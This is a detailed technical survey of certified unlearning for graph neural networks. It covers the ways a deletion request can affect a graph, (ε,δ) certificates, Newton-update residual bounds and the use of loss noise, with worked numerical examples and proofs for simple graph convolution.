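# Certified unlearning for graph neural networks

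## Graph neural networks, deletion requests and what a certificate promises

Certified unlearning removes the influence of particular training data from a machine-learning model without retraining it, and comes with a mathematical proof that the result is close to what retraining would have produced. Graph neural networks (GNNs) are models for data that form a network, such as people and their friendships, papers and their citations, or products that customers buy together. A GNN computes a representation of each node from its own features and those of nearby nodes. Deletion is harder than it is for a table of unconnected records because one person's data affects the representations of the people around them, and training fits the model to all of those representations at once.

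Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. The European Data Protection Board describes this right as one of the most frequently exercised in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). If a developer has trained a model on unlawfully obtained personal data, supervisory authorities might order that the dataset be erased or the model retrained, according to the law firm CMS in *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*.

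### How a model learns from a graph

Most of this literature studies node classification. Each node has a list of numbers, its features, which might record the words that occur in a paper. Some nodes also have a label, such as the paper's field, and the model predicts the labels of the rest. A GNN does this by message passing. In each round, every node collects the current representations of its neighbours, combines them into one vector and merges that vector with its own representation. After K rounds, a node's representation, or embedding, depends on everything within K edges of it, and a classifier turns the embedding into a predicted label.

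In a standard graph convolutional network, every round also multiplies the vectors by learned weights and applies a nonlinear function. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, suspected that most of the benefit came from the averaging, so they removed the nonlinear functions and merged the weights of all rounds into a single matrix. The result is simple graph convolution (SGC):

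$$Z = P^K X, \qquad \hat{Y} = \mathrm{softmax}(ZW).$$

Here X holds the features, one row per node, and P is a matrix that averages each row with the rows of its neighbours. Propagation applies P to the features K times to produce the embeddings Z. Only the weights W are trained, using ordinary logistic regression on Z. On citation and social networks, Wu and colleagues found accuracy comparable to that of full graph convolutional networks, in a fraction of the training time.

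The matrix P starts from the adjacency matrix A, which has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge. Adding the identity matrix gives every node a self-loop, a link to itself, so that its own features count in the average. The last step is to normalise by degree, the number of links each node has. Wu and colleagues use a symmetric form, which divides the entry for nodes i and j by $\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ is the degree of node i, including its self-loop. *Certified Graph Unlearning* (Chien, Pan and Milenkovic, 2022), the first work to certify deletion from a GNN, divides the entry by $d_i$ alone. This gives $P = \tilde{D}^{-1}\tilde{A}$, where $\tilde{A}$ is the adjacency matrix with self-loops and $\tilde{D}$ is the diagonal matrix of the degrees $d_i$. Each row of P then sums to one, so propagation is a plain average. Chien and colleagues chose this normalisation for the sake of their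 proofs, and report that accuracy stayed competitive.

SGC was a natural place to begin because, with a standard penalty on large weights, its training loss has exactly one minimum. Retraining would therefore give one definite set of weights, and one can measure how far an unlearned model's weights are from it. Nonlinear GNNs have no such definite set of weights to compare against, so their certificates need different arguments.

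Wang, Huai and Wang (2023), in *Inductive Graph Unlearning*, distinguish the transductive setting, where training and test nodes are in one fixed graph, from the inductive setting, where test nodes are not visible during training. In the transductive setting, unlabelled nodes are still included in the averaging, so a person whose label the developer never had can still have influenced the model and have a stake in deletion.

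### Three kinds of deletion request

Suppose three people are all linked to one another, and each has a single feature, with value 0.9 for node 1, 0.3 for node 2 and 0.6 for node 3. After one step of the plain averaging used by Chien and colleagues, each node's embedding is the mean of all three values, 0.6. The person at node 1 can make three different deletion requests.

| Request | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
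|---|---|---|---|
| None (original embeddings) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Delete node 1's feature | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Delete the edge between 1 and 2 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| Delete node 1 | – | 0.45 | 0.45 |

In a node feature request, the person stays in the graph with all their links, but the operator sets their features to zero. Chien and colleagues also remove the node's label, so the node drops out of the training loss. The zero still counts in everybody's average, so the embeddings fall to (0 + 0.3 + 0.6)/3 = 0.3. The placeholder's value is a convention, and *A Survey of Graph Unlearning* (Said, Tran and colleagues, 2023) allows ones as well as zeros. A one in this example would raise the embeddings to about 0.63, above where they started.

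An edge request leaves all features and labels in place. D'Angelo, Gullo and colleagues (2026), in *Lethe*, give the case of a social-network user who wants the record of a past interaction gone but intends to keep the account. Node 1 now averages 0.9 with 0.6, node 2 averages 0.3 with 0.6, and node 3, whose own links have not changed, keeps its value. (These figures depend on the plain average. Under the symmetric form they would be roughly 0.69, 0.39 and 0.69, and node 3 would move too, because the weights in its average depend on its neighbours' degrees.)

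Deleting the whole node removes its features, label and links. The average for each of the two remaining people then includes only their own value and the other's, which gives (0.3 + 0.6)/2 = 0.45 for both.

Without a graph, the classifier would work on the raw values 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, and deleting node 1's feature would change only the first. Certification methods for unconnected records therefore account for just the one row that disappears. Methods for graphs must also account for every surviving row that shifts, which is the central difficulty. K averaging steps cannot carry a change further than K edges, but the nodes within that distance can still be most of the graph. On small benchmark graphs such as Cora, a citation network of about 2,700 papers, D'Angelo and colleagues report that removing even 1% of the edges affects almost every node within two hops.

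### Why retraining is the reference

Deleting a record from the database does not change the model's weights, which still minimise a loss that included it. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* with a linear regression in which record i has a 1 in position i, zeros elsewhere and a target value of i. If training starts from zero weights, or penalises large ones, weight i ends up non-zero when record i was in the data and zero when it was not. Anyone who can read the weights can therefore tell which records were in the training data, even after those records have been deleted from the database.

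The straightforward remedy is to delete the data, recompute the embeddings on the smaller graph and retrain from scratch. Because the retrained model never uses the deleted data, it is the natural standard for judging methods that need less computation. D'Angelo and colleagues call it the "Gold Model". However, retraining a large model takes a lot of computation, and the operator would have to repeat it for each request.

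Retraining is a narrower standard than the word "forgetting" suggests. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that a retrained model may still classify a deleted example correctly, because it has learned the same pattern from other examples. Matching the retrained model therefore removes only what the original would not have learned without the deleted example. Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling this "untraining" and reserving "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. The limits of retraining matter for graphs because linked people tend to resemble one another and a deleted person's friends remain in the data. Gaur and Sharma (2026), in *Closed-Form Node Classification with Exact Graph Unlearning*, accordingly treat resistance to reconstruction of deleted nodes and edges as a separate property, which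 even a perfectly retrained GNN lacks.

Exact methods aim to reproduce the outcome of retraining with less computation. The best-known approach, SISA, splits the training records at random into disjoint shards, trains one model per shard and combines their predictions. A deletion then requires retraining only one small model. However, splitting a graph at random cuts many of its edges, which removes much of the information a GNN learns from. *Graph Unlearning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduced GraphEraser, which tries to keep nodes that belong together in the same shard. Standard community detection gave very uneven groups (on Cora's training graph of 2,166 nodes, the largest had 113 nodes and the smallest had 2), so GraphEraser caps the size of each shard. It then learns an importance score for each shard's model and weights the model's predictions by that score. Chen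 and colleagues measured average deletion times up to 2.06 times shorter than full retraining on their smallest dataset and up to 35.94 times shorter on their largest, with F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy) up to 62.5% higher than under random splitting.

Wang and colleagues object that GraphEraser's partitioning is too slow for graphs that keep changing, and that an update to one shard forces the operator to relearn the importance scores of all the others. Chien and colleagues class GraphEraser as an exact method, while Gaur and Sharma list it as approximate. The second view seems stricter and is probably better, because GraphEraser derives its shards from the graph. A deleted node has therefore already influenced which of its neighbours were grouped together, and retraining a single shard doesn't change that grouping.

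Gaur and Sharma achieve exact unlearning another way. They keep SGC's propagation but replace logistic regression with ridge regression, a penalised least-squares fit whose optimal weights have an explicit formula. After a deletion, they correct the terms of the formula that come from nodes within K edges of the change and solve again. This gives the same weights as full retraining, up to floating-point rounding. On ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph of 169,000 papers, this local update ran 21 to 45 times faster than solving the whole system from scratch. Logistic regression has no such formula and finds its weights by iterative search, so an update that doesn't repeat the search can only approximate the retrained weights.

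Approximate methods correct the existing weights, typically with a single Newton update, which takes little computation. The corrected weights will usually differ slightly from those that retraining would produce, and the certificate bounds how much this difference could reveal.

### The (ε,δ) guarantee

The standard definition compares probabilities rather than measuring the distance between the updated and retrained weights. Guo and colleagues reject a small distance as the criterion because of their regression example. If weight i should be zero and the update leaves it at 0.001, the distance is tiny, but the observer still learns that record i was in the data.

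Write D for the original training data and D′ for what remains after the deletion. Let $w^-$ be the weights that the unlearning method produces from the model trained on D, and $w_r$ the weights from retraining on D′. The method gives (ε,δ)-certified unlearning if, for every set S of possible weights,

$$\Pr[w^- \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[w_r \in S] + \delta,$$
$$\Pr[w_r \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[w^- \in S] + \delta.$$

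S can represent any test an observer could run on the weights. The updated and retrained models pass each test with nearly the same probability, up to a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ and a slack of δ. The slack covers rare outcomes for which the factor alone would fail. When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact.

Chien and colleagues mostly set ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001 in their experiments. With these values, if a retrained model passes some test 10% of the time, the updated model may pass it anywhere from about 3.7% to 27.2% of the time. This limits what an observer can infer from seeing the weights once, but not very tightly. With ε = 0.1, the range narrows to between 9.0% and 11.1%.

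The definition needs both inequalities. Suppose retraining spread its weights evenly over some range, and updating spread them evenly over the lower half. The first inequality would hold with ε = ln 2, about 0.69, and no slack. But an observer who found weights in the upper half could be certain they came from retraining.

All this assumes that training is random. Training a deep network is random because the initial weights and the order of the data vary between runs. But SGC with a penalised logistic loss has a single optimum, which every full training run reaches. Without added randomness, the updated and retrained weights would therefore both be fixed. Unless they were identical, some set S would contain one but not the other, and the guarantee would fail for every ε and every δ below 1. Certified methods for SGC therefore add a random term to the training loss (loss perturbation).

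Definitions also differ in how widely the inequalities must hold. Guo and colleagues require them for every dataset and every record someone might remove. Said and colleagues require them only for one fixed dataset and one forget set (the items to delete), which is a weaker condition.

The definition takes its form from differential privacy, the standard formal notion of privacy in data analysis. A training procedure is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, the same kind of inequality holds between a model trained on D and a model trained on D′, with no update to either. Differential privacy is therefore sufficient for certified unlearning. If the model would have been much the same without the record, the operator can honour the request by leaving the model unchanged. On a graph, this works only if the privacy guarantee defines "one record" as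 what the request removes. For example, a guarantee for single edges does not cover a request to delete a person and all their edges.

Differential privacy is not necessary for certified unlearning, however. Guo and colleagues give the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training data outright. It is therefore not differentially private, but removing a record from the stored data deletes it perfectly. Certified unlearning protects only the people who ask for their data to be deleted.

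Because of this narrower aim, certified unlearning loses less accuracy than differential privacy. A differentially private procedure must blur the contribution of every record in advance, and *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023) notes that it typically needs more data to reach the same accuracy. Full retraining loses no accuracy, but all of its extra computation falls at the moment of deletion. For graphs, Chien and colleagues reported that the private GNNs then available needed ε of at least 5 for reasonable accuracy when protecting a single node or edge, while their own unlearning method stayed competitive with retraining at ε = 1. An ε of 5 allows a factor of about 148 between the two probabilities, and an ε of 1 allows a factor of about 2.7. The comparison is rough because the code for the private GNNs was not public, so Chien and colleagues took the first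 figure from published results on other datasets.

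## From a small gradient residual to a certificate

Graph methods use a mechanism that Guo and colleagues designed for records with no links between them. A Newton update moves the trained weights close to those that retraining would produce, and random noise in the training loss hides the small difference that remains.

### The Newton update

Take m training records, where record i has a feature vector $x_i$ and a label $y_i$ of 1 or −1. Training minimises

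$$L(w; D) = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\ell(w^\top x_i, y_i) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2\Big],$$

where ℓ is a convex loss, such as the logistic loss, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. At the trained weights $w^*$ the gradient of this sum is zero. Deleting record m takes one term out of the sum, and the gradient of the remaining terms at $w^*$ is generally not zero. Retraining would find the weights at which it is.

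Close to $w^*$, the gradient is roughly a linear function of the weights. Its first-order Taylor expansion is

$$\nabla L(w; D') \approx \nabla L(w^*; D') + H\,(w - w^*),$$

where H is the Hessian of the loss on the remaining data, evaluated at $w^*$. Setting the right-hand side to zero and solving for w gives the Newton update:

$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \nabla L(w^*; D) - \nabla L(w^*; D').$$

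The first gradient in Δ is zero, so Δ is the second gradient with its sign reversed. For ordinary data, it equals the gradient of the deleted record's term, $\lambda w^* + \nabla \ell(w^{*\top} x_m, y_m)$. On a graph, Chien and colleagues add the change in every remaining term whose embedding changed. The update requires computing one Hessian and solving one linear system.

Suppose three people answer yes to a question and one answers no. A logistic model with a single weight and λ = 0.1 predicts each answer from one feature, which equals 1 for everyone. The person who answered no then asks for their data to be deleted.

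| | Weight | Gradient on the three remaining records |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.737 | −0.750 |
| After the Newton update | 1.521 | −0.082 |
| Retrained model | 1.634 | 0 |

One step removes about nine tenths of the gradient. What is left, 0.082 in size, is the gradient residual. It arises because the curvature of the logistic loss changes between the old weight and the new one, while the update assumes that the curvature stays at H all the way. In general,

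$$\nabla L(w^-; D') = (\bar{H} - H)\,H^{-1}\Delta,$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the average Hessian along the straight line from $w^*$ to $w^-$. (Chien and colleagues use the Hessian at a single intermediate point instead. With more than one weight such a point need not exist, but their bounds survive, because a limit that holds everywhere on the line also holds for the average.)

This expression leads to a bound that an operator can compute before seeing the data. Suppose that every feature vector has length at most 1, that the gradient of ℓ has length at most c, and that its second derivative changes at a rate of at most γ. The optimality condition then limits $w^*$ to length c/λ, so Δ has length at most 2c. The Hessian is at least λ(m − 1) in every direction, so the step is no longer than 2c/(λ(m − 1)). Over such a step, the Hessian changes by at most γ(m − 1) times the step's length. Multiplying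 these together gives Guo and colleagues' worst-case bound for one deletion:

$$\|\nabla L(w^-; D')\| \le \frac{4\gamma c^2}{\lambda^2 (m-1)}.$$

The residual also limits how far the updated weights can be from the retrained ones. After one deletion, the loss is strongly convex with constant λ(m − 1), meaning that the gradient grows at least that fast as one moves away from the minimum. Since the gradient is zero at $w_r$,

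$$\|w^- - w_r\| \le \frac{\|\nabla L(w^-; D')\|}{\lambda(m-1)}.$$

For a large training set, the denominator is close to λm. In the four-person example, the inequality bounds the distance by 0.082/0.3 = 0.27, and the true distance is 0.11. An operator can therefore bound the error without computing the retrained weights.

### Hiding the residual with noise

A small distance from the retrained weights is not enough for a certificate, as Guo and colleagues' regression example in the previous section showed. Anyone who holds the remaining data can compute the gradient at the published weights. This gradient is exactly zero after retraining, but after a Newton update it is nonzero and its direction depends on the deleted record.

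Guo and colleagues therefore add a random linear term to the loss, a technique that Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, developed for differential privacy. Before training, the operator draws a vector b of independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and then minimises

$$L_b(w; D) = L(w; D) + b^\top w.$$

The gradient of the extra term is b at all weights, so the term cancels out of Δ and does not change the Hessian. The formula for the Newton update therefore stays the same.

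The relevant residual is now the gradient of the perturbed loss $L_b$, $u = \nabla L(w^-; D') + b$. Chien and colleagues and Yi and Wei (2024), in *Scalable and Certifiable Graph Unlearning*, state the theorem's condition loosely, using the unperturbed loss $L$. The two gradients differ by $b$, as *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) notes, so after noisy training the unperturbed gradient is roughly as large as the noise. The condition is therefore useful only if it refers to $L_b$.

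Rearranging the definition of u gives

$$\nabla L(w^-; D') + (b - u) = 0.$$

This is the condition for minimizing the loss on the remaining data with noise vector b − u. The updated weights therefore approximately solve the operator's problem and exactly solve a slightly different one, in which the noise vector has shifted by the residual.

For a fixed dataset, each noise vector leads to one minimiser, and each possible weight vector w comes from exactly one noise vector, $-\nabla L(w; D')$. An observer with the remaining data can therefore convert the weights into a noise vector and back without loss. That vector is a fresh Gaussian draw centred on zero after retraining, and b − u after an update. Comparing the two models therefore reduces to comparing these two vectors. If u is fixed, they follow Gaussian distributions of the same width whose centres are ‖u‖ apart.

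Differential privacy requires a longer argument because the two models come from different datasets. The map from noise to weights therefore differs between them, and Chaudhuri and colleagues also have to bound a ratio of Jacobian determinants, which measure how much each map stretches volume. In unlearning, both models are solutions to a problem on the same remaining data, so the determinants cancel.

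### The theorem and the residual budget

Suppose the residual norm is at most ε′. (The symbol is standard, but ε′ is a bound on a gradient and has nothing to do with the privacy parameter ε.) Guo and colleagues' theorem states that if b is Gaussian with scale cε′/ε for some c > 0, the Newton update gives (ε,δ)-certified unlearning with

$$\delta = 1.5\,e^{-c^2/2}.$$

To see where this comes from, take a noise vector v from the distribution centred on zero and compare its probability density with its density under the shifted distribution. The logarithm of the ratio is

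$$\frac{2\,v^\top u + \|u\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The logarithm of the density ratio is Gaussian, with mean $s^2/2$ and standard deviation $s$, where $s = \|u\|/\sigma$ is the size of the shift relative to the noise. The theorem's choice of $\sigma$ ensures that $s$ is at most $\varepsilon/c$. The ratio can then exceed $e^{\varepsilon}$ only when a standard normal variable exceeds $c - \varepsilon/(2c)$, which by the usual normal tail bound has probability at most $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{\varepsilon/2}e^{-c^2/2}$. For $\varepsilon$ up to about 2.2, this is below $1.5\,e^{-c^2/2}$. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ in the definition accounts for outcomes where the ratio is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, and $\delta$ bounds the probability of the remaining outcomes. The same calculation with the two distributions exchanged gives the other inequality.

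Papers differ on whether cε′/ε is a variance or a standard deviation. Guo and colleagues write the distribution as $\mathcal{N}(0, c\varepsilon'/\varepsilon)^d$, where d is the number of weights. By the usual convention, the second entry would be a variance. Chien and colleagues copy this form in their theorem, but their algorithm draws b with standard deviation α. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) also uses a standard deviation.

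In the proof, the guarantee depends on ‖u‖/σ, where σ is a standard deviation, so cε′/ε is a standard deviation too. Reading it as a variance can break the guarantee. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, c is about 4.39. If the residual bound ε′ is 10, the noise needs a standard deviation of 43.9. Taking 43.9 as the variance would give a standard deviation of only 6.6, and the true δ would be about 0.32.

In practice operators usually apply the theorem in reverse. They fix the noise level α in advance, choose ε and δ, and ask how large a residual the noise can hide. Solving the formula for δ gives $c = \sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)}$, and setting α = cε′/ε then gives the residual budget:

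$$\varepsilon'_{\max} = \frac{\alpha\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)}}.$$

*Hard to Forget* (2021) gives the same threshold for when Guo and colleagues' algorithm must retrain. With Chien and colleagues' default settings of α = 0.1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the square root in the threshold is √(2 ln 15,000), or about 4.39, so the budget is 0.1/4.39, or about 0.023. The residuals from successive requests all count toward this budget.

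The formula is slightly cautious at these settings. The exact conversion between Gaussian shifts and (ε,δ) by Benarroch and colleagues would allow a residual of about 0.031. At large ε, however, the formula understates δ. With ε = 10 and the same c, the true δ is about 0.0002, twice the nominal value.

For logistic regression, Chien and colleagues set c = 1 and γ = 1/4 in the worst-case bound, which becomes 1/(λ²(m − 1)). At their default λ = 0.01, a model with 1,000 training records has a bound of about 10, more than 400 times the budget of 0.023. The training set would need about 440,000 records for the worst-case bound to certify even one deletion. More noise raises the budget in proportion, and stronger regularisation lowers the bound, but both move the model away from the weights that fit the data best. Guo and colleagues therefore also derived a data-dependent bound, which an operator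 computes from the actual features, Hessian and update.

### Why squared loss leaves no residual

The residual comes entirely from the change in the Hessian along the step. With squared loss, the second derivative is constant, so the Hessian depends on the features but not on the weights. Then $\bar{H} = H$, the Taylor expansion is exact, and a single Newton update gives the retrained weights.

Suppose three people report the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and the model's one weight minimises half the total squared error, without a penalty. The weight is then the mean, 3. If the third person leaves, the gradient on the other two is (3 − 1) + (3 − 2) = 3, and the Hessian is 2. The update subtracts 3/2 from the weight, which gives 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2.

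Chien and colleagues accordingly give a (0,0) guarantee for least-squares regression on graphs, without adding noise to the loss. For the same reason, *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) omits the accuracy comparison for the Newton method under squared loss. Gaur and Sharma's ridge-regression approach relies on the same property, but its drawback is that the model must fit class labels with a loss meant for numerical targets.

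Even here, the gradient residual is zero only if training reached the exact minimum. If training stops early, with a gradient g on the full data, the update cancels the deleted record's contribution but leaves g unchanged. Benarroch and colleagues measured this on a ridge regression that predicts depth from 38,400 image patches. They trained by gradient descent with noise of standard deviation 0.5, then deleted one patch with a Newton update.

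| Gradient steps | Residual after the update |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 451.6 |
| 5,000 | 1.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.47 |
| 20,000 | 0.47 |

After 1,000 steps, the theorem's formula gives an ε of about 4,000, which guarantees nothing. After 20,000 steps, it gives about 4.4. The residual stops falling at 0.47, probably because the experiments used single-precision arithmetic. An operator could avoid most of this by computing the Newton step from the full gradient on the remaining data, which includes g, instead of from Δ alone. For squared loss, that step reaches the minimum from any starting point.

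The same caution applies to logistic regression. Chien and colleagues start their running total of residual bounds at zero after each training run, which assumes that the optimiser has reached the exact minimum. Their optimiser, L-BFGS, converges much faster than plain gradient descent on problems like this, so the omission is probably minor, but a strict certificate would require adding the leftover training gradient to that total.

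### When the residual depends on the noise

The comparison of two shifted Gaussians assumes u is fixed. It also works if u is random but independent of b, since the guarantee then holds for each value of u and hence on average. But a Newton update starts from $w^*$, which depends on b, so the residual also depends on b. Chien and colleagues' version of the theorem requires a bound ε′ independent of b, whereas Yi and Wei omit this condition.

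Even a constant bound on the residual's length is not enough. If an update's residual always rounded each entry of b to the nearest multiple of 0.000001, its length would be far below any realistic budget, but the noise vector an observer recovers would always lie on a grid. After retraining, the recovered vector would lie on that grid with probability zero, so the observer could distinguish the two models perfectly by checking whether the weights correspond to a grid point.

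For a smooth loss such as the logistic, a Newton update avoids such contrived behavior because its residual varies smoothly with b. A complete proof would have to use that smoothness. Where b − u is a one-to-one function of b, its density is the Gaussian density at b divided by the Jacobian determinant of the map from b to b − u. Guo and colleagues' proof includes the Gaussian density but omits the determinant.

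*Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) covers a closely related problem, in which gradient descent trains a model on a noisy loss for a finite number of steps. Its proof first shows that the map from noise to weights is smooth and invertible on a suitable region, then bounds a Gaussian ratio and a Jacobian ratio separately. A similar argument might work for the Newton update. With many training records, b changes the weights very little, so the missing factor should be close to one. But the determinant combines small effects from every weight in the model, and the certificate would be incomplete without a bound on that determinant.

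The worst-case bound has a smaller problem. Its derivation assumes that $w^*$ has length at most c/λ, which is correct for training without noise. With noise, this limit rises by ‖b‖/(λm), and the limit on Δ rises from 2c to 2c + ‖b‖/m. Because b is Gaussian, it can be arbitrarily long, so no constant covers every draw. The operator can instead use a limit on ‖b‖ that holds with high probability, and add the probability of exceeding it to δ. For 1,400 weights and α = 0.1, ‖b‖ exceeds 4.3 with probability below 0.00001. With 1,000 training records, allowing for a length of 4.3 raises the bound by less than half a percent.

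Data-dependent bounds are harder to repair. The operator computes them at $w^*$, so they change with b. If the operator releases an update only when its bound is within a fixed budget, every released update has a residual below a constant, but the Jacobian problem remains and the check adds a selection effect. Suppose the bound exceeds the budget for 10% of possible noise vectors, and the operator responds by retraining with a fresh draw. Even if every actual residual were zero, the released model would have a noise vector from that group only 1% of the time, because both draws would have to fall in it. A model retrained from the start would have a noise vector from that group 10% of the time. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the definition requires the released model's probability to be at least 3.7%, so 1% is too low.

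The selection effect disappears if the bound is clearly below or above the budget for almost every noise vector b, because b then has almost no influence on the decision. It matters when the bound is close to the budget. Benarroch and colleagues had the same difficulty in their ridge experiment. They derived a residual bound that holds with high probability over b, found it extremely conservative, and used the measured residual in the formula instead. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but the resulting ε is an estimate that the theorem does not strictly guarantee. Certificates that rely on data-dependent bounds have the same weakness.

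Adding noise to the weights after the update avoids the dependence. In *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022), the operator adds Gaussian noise scaled to the distance between the updated and retrained weights. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* analyses a Newton method of this type, in which the noise for deleting k of n records grows with k²/n². The operator draws this noise after computing the update, so the noise is independent of the residual and the comparison of two shifted Gaussians applies directly. Training can then be deterministic, so a data-dependent bound does not vary with any noise. *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation* (2024) combines both kinds of noise for private training. The operator perturbs the loss, stops optimising once the gradient is below a threshold τ, and adds enough output noise to hide the largest distance that such a gradient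 allows.

Output noise disturbs the model more than loss noise does. It must cover the distance that the strong-convexity inequality allows, and that inequality assumes the weakest possible curvature in every direction. Loss noise moves the weights less in directions where the data make the loss curve more steeply. In the four-person example, hiding the residual of 0.082 at ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001 takes loss noise with a standard deviation of 0.36, which shifts the retrained weight by roughly 0.5. Output noise would need a standard deviation of about 1.2.

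## Bounding the residual when a node or edge is deleted

To certify a deletion from a graph, an operator needs a bound on the gradient residual that accounts for every node whose embedding changes. Chien and colleagues proved such bounds for SGC under all three kinds of deletion request. Their proofs explain why some people's data is harder to delete than others', but the bounds are too large to certify any deletion on graphs of realistic size. Chien, Pan and Milenkovic call the approach "approximate graph unlearning" in the conference version of the work, *Efficient Model Updates for Approximate Unlearning of Graph-Structured Data*.

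### The gradient change on a graph

Let $z_i$ be the embedding of node i before the deletion (row i of $Z = P^K X$) and $z_i'$ its embedding afterwards. Nodes 1 to m have labels, and the person at node m asks for their features to be deleted. The training loss is the same penalised sum as for unconnected records, with $z_i$ in place of $x_i$. The gradient change in the Newton update then becomes

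$$\Delta = \lambda w^* + \nabla\ell(w^{*\top} z_m, y_m) + \sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\Big[\nabla\ell(w^{*\top} z_i, y_i) - \nabla\ell(w^{*\top} z_i', y_i)\Big].$$

The part before the sum is the deleted node's own contribution, which also appears in Guo and colleagues' formula. The sum, here called the neighbourhood term, runs over the remaining training nodes and compares each node's gradient at its old and new embeddings. Without a graph, K is 0, so the remaining nodes' embeddings don't change and the neighbourhood term is zero.

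Deleting an edge leaves every node in the training set, so Δ consists only of the neighbourhood term, summed over all m nodes. The same is true when the deleted node has no label, because it never had its own loss term.

The three-person example from the first section shows what happens if an operator ignores the neighbourhood term. All three nodes start with an embedding of 0.6, and deleting node 1's feature lowers the embeddings of nodes 2 and 3 to 0.3. Suppose nodes 1 and 3 have the label "yes", node 2 has the label "no", and λ = 0.1.

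| | Weight |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.528 |
| Newton update without the neighbourhood term | −0.289 |
| Newton update with the full Δ | −0.0004 |
| Retrained model | 0 |

Retraining gives a weight of zero because the two remaining people have the same embedding and opposite labels. The full update almost reaches zero. Without the neighbourhood term, the update overshoots, and the weight ends up more than half as far from zero as it was in the original model.

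### Assumptions about the loss

The proofs require five assumptions. In the table, ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the score $w^\top z_i$, which the classifier turns into a prediction.

| Assumption | Value for logistic loss |
|---|---|
| The gradient of each node's loss has length at most c | c = 1 |
| ℓ″ changes at a rate of at most γ₂ | γ₂ = 1/4 |
| Every feature vector has length at most 1 | – |
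| ℓ′ changes at a rate of at most γ₁ | γ₁ = 1/4 |
| ℓ′ is at most c₁ in size | c₁ = 1 |

Guo and colleagues needed only the conditions on the gradient, ℓ″ and the features. Chien and colleagues added the two conditions on ℓ′ to control the neighbourhood term. The feature condition doesn't depend on the loss, and an operator can meet it by rescaling the features.

The logistic constants follow from the sigmoid function σ, which turns a score into a probability between 0 and 1. The size of ℓ′ is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label, so it cannot exceed 1. This probability changes at the rate σ(1 − σ), which has a maximum of 1/4 at σ = 1/2. A node's gradient is ℓ′ times its embedding, so c = 1 holds if no embedding is longer than 1.

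γ₂ = 1/4 is valid but larger than necessary. The derivative of ℓ″ is σ(1 − σ)(1 − 2σ), which never exceeds 1/(6√3), or about 0.096. Using that value for γ₂ would make each of the following bounds about 2.6 times smaller.

For problems with several classes, Chien and colleagues suggest training one yes-or-no classifier per class, which leaves the constants unchanged. However, an observer who sees all the classifiers can combine information from them. For Cora, which has seven classes, the combined shift can be √7 (about 2.6) times the limit for one classifier if each classifier has its own independent noise vector.

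### The three bounds

Let d be the degree of the deleted node, including its self-loop. After the deletion of a node's features, the residual satisfies

$$\|\nabla L(w^-; D')\| \le \frac{\gamma_2\big(2c\lambda + (c\gamma_1 + c_1\lambda)\,d\big)^2}{\lambda^4(m-1)}.$$

After the deletion of an edge,

$$\|\nabla L(w^-; D')\| \le \frac{16\,\gamma_2 K^2 (c\gamma_1 + c_1\lambda)^2}{\lambda^4 m},$$

and after the deletion of a whole node,

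$$\|\nabla L(w^-; D')\| \le \frac{\gamma_2\big(2c\lambda + K(c\gamma_1 + c_1\lambda)(2d-1)\big)^2}{\lambda^4(m-1)}.$$

All three are worst-case bounds. An operator can evaluate them from the degree, the number of propagation steps and the size of the training set, without training a model.

### Proof for a deleted feature

The previous section gave the residual as $(\bar{H} - H)H^{-1}\Delta$, where $\bar{H}$ is the average Hessian along the step. The same formula holds on a graph, because the gradient on the remaining data starts at $-\Delta$ and, by Taylor's theorem, changes by $\bar{H}H^{-1}\Delta$ over the step. So the residual is at most the change in the Hessian times the length of the step.

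Each remaining node adds a term $\ell''\, z_i' z_i'^\top$ to the Hessian. If the weights move a distance $s$, the node's score changes by at most $s\|z_i'\|$, so $\ell''$ changes by at most $\gamma_2 s\|z_i'\|$. The matrix $z_i' z_i'^\top$ has norm $\|z_i'\|^2$, so the node's term in the Hessian changes by at most $\gamma_2 s\|z_i'\|^3$.

Propagation only takes averages, and an average of vectors of length at most 1 also has length at most 1, so the embeddings stay within this limit after K rounds. The cube of each embedding's length is then at most 1, and the m − 1 remaining nodes together change the Hessian by at most $\gamma_2 (m-1)\|H^{-1}\Delta\|$.

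Strong convexity limits the step to $\|\Delta\|/(\lambda(m-1))$. Putting the two limits together gives

$$\|\nabla L(w^-; D')\| \le \frac{\gamma_2\|\Delta\|^2}{\lambda^2(m-1)}.$$

(This allows for the largest Hessian change anywhere along the step. Averaging over the step would halve the bound.)

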